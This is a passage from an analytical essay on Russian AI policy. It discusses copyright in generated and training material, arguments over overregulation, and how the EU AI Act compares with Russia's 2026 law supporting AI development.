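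The declaration deals only with the user's picture, and it lets a company take almost any position on who owns that picture, as long as the company publishes its position. But user terms bind only the company and its users. If the terms give a user all rights in a picture and a stranger copies it, the user still has to show that the law recognises those rights.

In November 2024 Russian law gave little guidance on copyright in generated material. *Использование генеративного ИИ для создания профессионального и любительского контента* (2024) ("Using generative AI to create professional and amateur content"), a set of slides from a Russian legal bureau, lists among the difficulties a lack of principles for deciding who counts as the author or owner. It also notes that users can't predict exactly what a system will produce, which makes it less clear that the result is their own creative work.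 A further difficulty it lists is that nobody can establish exactly which sources a generated picture borrows from, so the picture might count as an adaptation of somebody else's work.

Question 21 of the White Paper advises users to read the service's terms and keep a record of the system's settings, the datasets behind it and their own contribution, which can help them show originality and claim rights. An artist can easily save prompts and drafts, but users of a commercial service often have no way to find out which datasets the developer trained it on.

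### Permission to train

The declaration doesn't address training on copyrighted works. The White Paper has one sentence on it, which advises developers to take copyright rules into account when they train a generative model or create a dataset. That advice is reasonable but doesn't settle much, because the dispute is over what those rules require.

The 2025 article puts more weight on access to data. Neznamov and colleagues call data essential for AI progress and report that the revised national strategy aims to create conditions for training large generative models on big data. The access rules they describe mostly concern anonymised personal and medical records. They don't discuss whether authors should be able to refuse the use of their copyrighted work for training or charge for it.

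Rights holders want developers to ask permission before training models on their work. Whether developers need it depends largely on whether training fits an existing exception, such as quotation, which copyright law allows without the author's consent. The Kommersant headline of May 2026 rejected the comparison with quotation. Someone who quotes a novel takes a passage and names the author, while a developer may train a model on the whole book without naming anyone. Developers can reply that a large language model needs text from far more authors than any company could trace and sign contracts with. That is a good reason to consider a new exception or a collective licence, but it doesn't show that present law allows the copying.

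An earlier draft of the AI law would have settled the matter largely in the developers' favour. According to Lidings' *Draft Law on AI Technology Regulation*, it expressly allowed them to extract data from a work for training if they had a lawfully obtained copy or the work was publicly available. If the illustrator had posted her drawings openly online, the developer could have used them without asking. If she had sold them only in a book, buying a copy would apparently have been enough. The draft also made developers guarantee that the results infringed nobody's rights, so she might still have had a claim over a picture that reproduced one of hers.

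The law that parliament passed includes neither side's rule. By June 2026 the government had moved copyright and training on protected data out of the bill and into future subordinate acts, www1.ru reported. But exceptions to copyright are in the Civil Code, and a government decree probably could not add one. The August draft would amend the Civil Code as well as the AI law, but it is unclear whether the amendments would cover training. Unless they do, an author who objects to training on their work will have to ask a court to apply general copyright rules that were not written with training in mind.

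## Overregulation, the EU AI Act and Russia's own path

Parliament can regulate labels, deepfakes and training data by law now, or it can rely on voluntary codes first and legislate later. Several Russian bankers and officials favour starting with voluntary codes and warn against overregulation. Some contrast Russia with the European Union, whose AI Act covers the whole economy.

### Who has warned about overregulation

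Neznamov is not known to have warned of overregulation or criticised the EU AI Act in a press statement while speaking only for himself. The closest is the 2025 article he wrote with Elvira Chache and Daria Churilova. The Alliance's report on the July 2024 meeting of the Code's signatories doesn't attribute the comparison with stricter countries to him.

Neznamov's colleagues and the central bank have been blunter than he has. In December 2024, Alexander Vedyakhin of Sberbank argued that overregulation in the EU gave Russian AI an advantage, according to Brussels Signal's *EU overregulation gives edge to Russian AI, Moscow bank boss says* (2024). Vedyakhin's statement is good evidence of Sberbank's view, but not necessarily of Neznamov's.

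In May 2026 Elvira Nabiullina, the head of the central bank, called overregulation the main AI risk "right now", according to Interfax's *CBR, banks see excessive regulation as main risk for AI development* (2026). She wanted a law that defined general concepts and encouraged Russian models, but she objected to detailed restrictions based on risks that, in her view, not everyone understands. Three days later, the Bank of Russia's *AI in finance* (2026) named soft regulation as one of two key areas for AI in the financial market.

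### The 2025 article and hybrid regulation

*What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?* mostly surveys strategies, laws and standards. Neznamov and colleagues conclude that Russia is building a comprehensive system from statutes, ethical codes and technical standards instead of copying the EU's single act. Churilova had held a similar view since at least 2021, when she and two co-authors wrote that ethics could regulate AI alongside law and standardisation.

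The law, the standards and the Code do different jobs. Suppose a hospital buys a program that reads X-rays. If the program counts as a medical product, the law requires its manufacturer to register it with the health regulator. Twelve national standards on AI in clinical medicine help to test it. The Code covers matters that neither the law nor the standards settle, such as how openly the hospital tells patients about the program.

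The article also describes the National AI Strategy, which Putin revised in February 2024. The new version has 28 regulatory areas, compared with nine in the original, but many of the tasks loosen rules. They include giving developers access to anonymised data and removing unjustified restrictions on large generative models. Another task is to define the limits of developers' responsibility, which could help either developers or victims, depending on where the limits are set.

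Neznamov and his co-authors don't oppose legislation as such. They describe the February 2025 draft AI law without criticizing it. They eventually want a "comprehensive" legal system, but prefer to build it gradually, through many documents.

They don't set out their reasons step by step. *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model* (Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion and explains more of the reasoning. Together, the two articles support an argument with four premises.

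### Premise one: the technology changes faster than statutes

Buryaga and colleagues at HSE University write that no single framework law could currently regulate the many AI technologies, and that drafting one artificially would hold the technology back. They want the law to develop in steps so that rigid barriers don't appear too early.

Putin approved Russia's National AI Strategy in October 2019, and by February 2024 it needed ten new definitions, including one for large generative models. A detailed AI statute from 2019 would probably have lacked the same definitions.

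But parliament can amend a statute too. It passed the law on regulatory sandboxes in 2020 and changed it in 2021 and 2024. It can also leave technical details to government decrees, which are easier to revise. One counterargument is that companies must obey an outdated rule until somebody changes it, and legislators may have more urgent things to do.

Russia's new AI law offers some support for that reply. According to Sostav, it covers "large foundation models" with at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Phones can already run models of that size, so the threshold hardly singles out powerful systems. The definition also requires a model to perform complex intellectual tasks at a human level, which is harder to measure. The weak threshold is a reason to keep such numbers out of statutes, but it doesn't justify having no statute at all.

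### Premise two: existing law already covers many harms

Russia had rules on medical software, personal data and recommender systems before it had an AI law. General law also applies to AI. A phone scam that uses a synthetic voice is still fraud, and a person who causes harm may owe compensation whatever tool they used.

In April 2024, a month after the Alliance adopted its declaration, Alexander Khinshtein, then chairman of the Duma's information policy committee, welcomed such documents but said that AI needed a law of its own. His reason, according to Interfax's *AI law necessary in Russia* (2024), was that only two Russian laws mentioned AI, and only in passing. He added that the law shouldn't hamper development, which put him close to Nabiullina's position.

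Counting mentions of AI is a weak test, because a law can apply to AI without naming it. Liability is a better reason for concern. Neznamov and colleagues report that Putin issued instructions on responsibility for AI harm after a conference in 2021, a government meeting in 2023 and another conference in November 2023. He probably would not have needed to return to the subject if existing law were clear.

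A law of July 2024 solved part of the problem. Companies in a sandbox must now insure their liability for harm to people and property, and a commission examines what happened and who was responsible. These rules help a pedestrian hit by a driverless car in a sandbox, but not a patient who follows bad advice from an ordinary chatbot. That patient may struggle to prove whether the fault lies with the model's developer, the company that built the app, or both.

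Opponents of a comprehensive law can answer that parliament could address liability separately. That seems right, but parliament would still have to pass a statute to do so.

### Premise three: heavy duties slow domestic developers

A developer that must document, test and certify each model has less money and time to build the next one. Large companies can spread the cost over many customers, so the burden is probably heavier for a start-up than for Sberbank.

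The article's main evidence about AI developers comes from two surveys, in which the share who saw regulation as a major obstacle to AI progress fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. The government's National AI Development Center carried out the second survey with the All-Russia Public Opinion Research Center.

These figures weaken any claim that Russia was already overregulated in 2023. More than three-quarters of the developers didn't see regulation as a major obstacle, as Neznamov and his co-authors point out. The share who did also fell while the state was adding rules, so more rules don't necessarily lead to more complaints.

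The figures are less useful as evidence about a future law. Developers in 2023 were judging the light regime they worked under, and the survey didn't test how they would feel about a law like the EU's. Supporters of that regime could cite the survey as evidence that it was working. It is fairer to conclude that developers were reasonably content under light regulation, which doesn't show that stricter rules would slow anyone down.

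The fall has several possible explanations. Sandboxes may have removed some barriers. Other problems, such as getting chips after the 2022 sanctions, may have made regulation seem minor. Some of the most dissatisfied developers may have left the country. The article doesn't separate these causes.

Vedyakhin's own remarks suggest that law was not the main constraint. In the comments praising supportive regulation, he also said that sanctions were aimed at limiting Russia's computing power and that Russia was trying to make up for the shortage with talented scientists and engineers.

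### Premise four: codes, standards and sandboxes can fill the gaps

A regulatory sandbox lets named companies test a technology under relaxed rules for a limited time, so the state can see what goes wrong before it writes a permanent rule. In one sandbox, Yandex may test cars in parts of Moscow with a test driver in a front seat. In the Skolkovo innovation center and the town of Innopolis, it may test cars with nobody inside if a human operator controls them remotely. Another sandbox allows six companies to run driverless trucks for three years on highways including the M-11 between Moscow and St Petersburg.

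According to Buryaga and colleagues, 13 of Russia's 16 sandboxes in 2025 concerned unmanned vehicles. Legislators therefore learned little from them about chatbots or image generators. A more basic problem is that a sandbox works by suspending a rule, and where generative AI faces few specific rules, there is little to suspend, except perhaps in areas such as personal data. Sandboxes also need a statute to create them, so unlike a code, they aren't an alternative to legislation.

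Standards have similar gaps in coverage. The state planned 131 of them in its 2021–2024 programme, in areas from data and education to construction and water transport. Standards can help a buyer compare two systems, but they don't settle whether a company must label a video or get an actor's consent.

The government was also slow to carry out its own plan. Neznamov and colleagues write that it had fulfilled "more than half" of the provisions in its framework for AI and robotics by the time the framework expired, so a large share may have remained undone.

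Codes address generative AI more directly, but the Alliance's declaration shows that they can do little about a company that ignores them. The fourth premise is therefore the weakest of the four.

### Two uses of "horizontal"

Lawyers usually call an AI law horizontal if it covers every sector, and vertical if it covers only one, such as medicine. By that definition, the EU AI Act is horizontal, and Russia's separate rules on vehicles and medical software are vertical.

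The 2025 article uses the word "horizontal" confusingly. It first says that the world is cautious about "universal horizontal legislation". Two pages later, it says that Russia, unlike the EU with its universal act, has chosen a horizontal model instead of a vertical one.

The two passages probably use "horizontal" in different senses. In the first it describes a single statute for everything, while in the second it seems to describe a policy that reaches all sectors through many documents, such as the national strategy, the Code and the general standards. Buryaga and colleagues support this reading when they describe the system planned in the Russian strategy as both comprehensive and decentralised. On this reading, both Russia and the EU cover the whole economy, but the EU does so mainly with one binding act.

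This explanation is incomplete, because the binding rules that the article describes in most detail are sectoral, and the authors don't explain why that doesn't make the overall model at least partly vertical. They may have meant to contrast Russia with a centralised system, or the translation may have distorted their wording. "Hybrid" describes their view more clearly.

### What the EU AI Act requires

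The EU Act sorts AI systems by risk. As the law firm Revera summarises it, there are four levels.

- **Unacceptable risk:** the Act bans the practice. Social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment is an example.
- **High risk:** developers must meet strict requirements, including risk management, documentation and human oversight. Software that ranks job applicants usually falls here.
- **Limited risk:** companies must be open about the use of AI. This covers most chatbots and deepfakes.
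- **Minimal risk:** the Act adds no new duties. A spam filter is an example.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include large language models. Under Article 53, their developers must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess risks and report serious incidents. Some of these rules are lighter for open-source models.

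Under Article 50, developers must make sure people know that they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious, and must add machine-readable marks to synthetic content. Anyone who uses AI professionally to produce a deepfake must disclose it, though the rule is milder for evident art or satire. The White Paper recommends similar measures, but in the EU a regulator can fine a company that doesn't comply.

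The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. An editorial in Nezavisimaya Gazeta (2024) gave 2 February 2025 as the deadline for implementing it, but it was mainly the bans that took effect then. The duties for general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025. Under the original text, transparency duties and most high-risk duties apply from August 2026, and duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, and giving existing generative services more time to mark their output as AI-generated.

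### Does the criticism fit the Act?

The 2025 article calls the EU Act universal and comprehensive and contrasts flexible regulation with a "one-size-fits-all approach". It doesn't examine particular clauses, so the criticism is very general.

Calling the EU AI Act "universal" is mostly fair. It covers all sectors and applies to companies outside the EU when their systems affect people inside it, so a Russian developer that offered a chatbot to users in Germany would have to comply. It exempts military uses and scientific research, among others.

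"One-size-fits-all" describes the Act less well, because the duties depend on how a system is used, even when the software is much the same. At the end of 2025 Sberbank issued a loan to a company without any employee taking part, according to AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin* (2026). If a bank in the EU did the same, the system would probably not be high-risk, because the relevant entry covers the creditworthiness of natural persons. A similar system for consumer loans would normally be high-risk.

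The Act also has some flexibility. It relies on technical standards and codes of practice, requires EU countries to provide sandboxes, and lets the Commission update the list of high-risk uses. Neznamov and his co-authors recommend these tools, among others, for Russia. The main difference is that in the EU they support a binding law, while in Russia they were meant to provide much of the regulation before one existed.

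The critics have a better argument in the Act's history. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT, and legislators had to add most of the rules on general-purpose models during negotiations. The later proposal to postpone high-risk duties, partly because standards weren't ready, also suggests the EU's timetable was too fast. None of this shows that the Act slowed European developers, and most of the high-risk duties had yet to apply when the article appeared in 2025.

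### From regulating AI to supporting it

Russia came close to a broader law. Buryaga and colleagues report that the draft under discussion in 2025 took a risk-based approach. In March 2026 the digital ministry was working on rules that would require companies to warn customers about AI and transfer them to a human on request, according to www1.ru's *The Right to Human Contact* (2026).

A draft titled "On the fundamentals of state regulation of the spheres of application of artificial intelligence technologies" appeared on 18 March. It covered the full cycle of developing, introducing and using AI systems, according to BGP Litigation's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026) ("The AI law in Russia").

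Business FM reported that by 22 June the bill had shifted its focus to foundation models and would not ban foreign ones. CNews described the reworking as serious. The Duma then passed the bill in all three readings within two days. Its new title was "On supporting the development of artificial intelligence technologies". The law's aims include faster adoption of large foundation models, state support for research, and technological independence. It is unclear whether the law keeps the right to a human operator.

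CNews also reports that the law provides for training models on copyrighted works, so it may settle more of that dispute than accounts of the June bill suggested. Most of the law took effect on 1 September 2026. The intellectual property provisions and the labelling clause follow in March 2027.

The law creates two categories of favoured model. A model is "sovereign" only if Russian companies develop it entirely, while a "national" model may include foreign components and open-source software. A Russian firm that adapted an open Chinese model could therefore seek "national" status but not "sovereign" status. Data centres must be in Russia, and Russian legal entities must own the infrastructure.

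Besides deciding what support developers receive, the government can decide when organisations must use only sovereign or national models. If it applied such a rule to hospitals, a hospital that preferred a foreign model could not use it, and a Russian developer whose model qualified would gain a customer. Although the law places few duties on developers, it could become quite restrictive for their clients.

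Neznamov is not known to have commented on the law. The AI Alliance reported that in July 2026 Vedyakhin called a sovereign AI stack (a country's own chain of AI technology) a strategic response to possible limits on foreign models. That fits the law's aims, but he was discussing access to Chinese models. A day later the Alliance described its work as developing standards and codes of ethics, without mentioning the law the Duma had just passed.

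The final text is closer to what Vedyakhin and Nabiullina wanted than the March draft was. But there is no public evidence that they, Neznamov or the Alliance caused the change. The ministry, the government and other companies had their own reasons to prefer a narrower law.

The argument about overregulation continued in late November 2026, when an expert told Business FM that a new document from the digital ministry could slow the development of Russian models because companies would face many bureaucratic obstacles.
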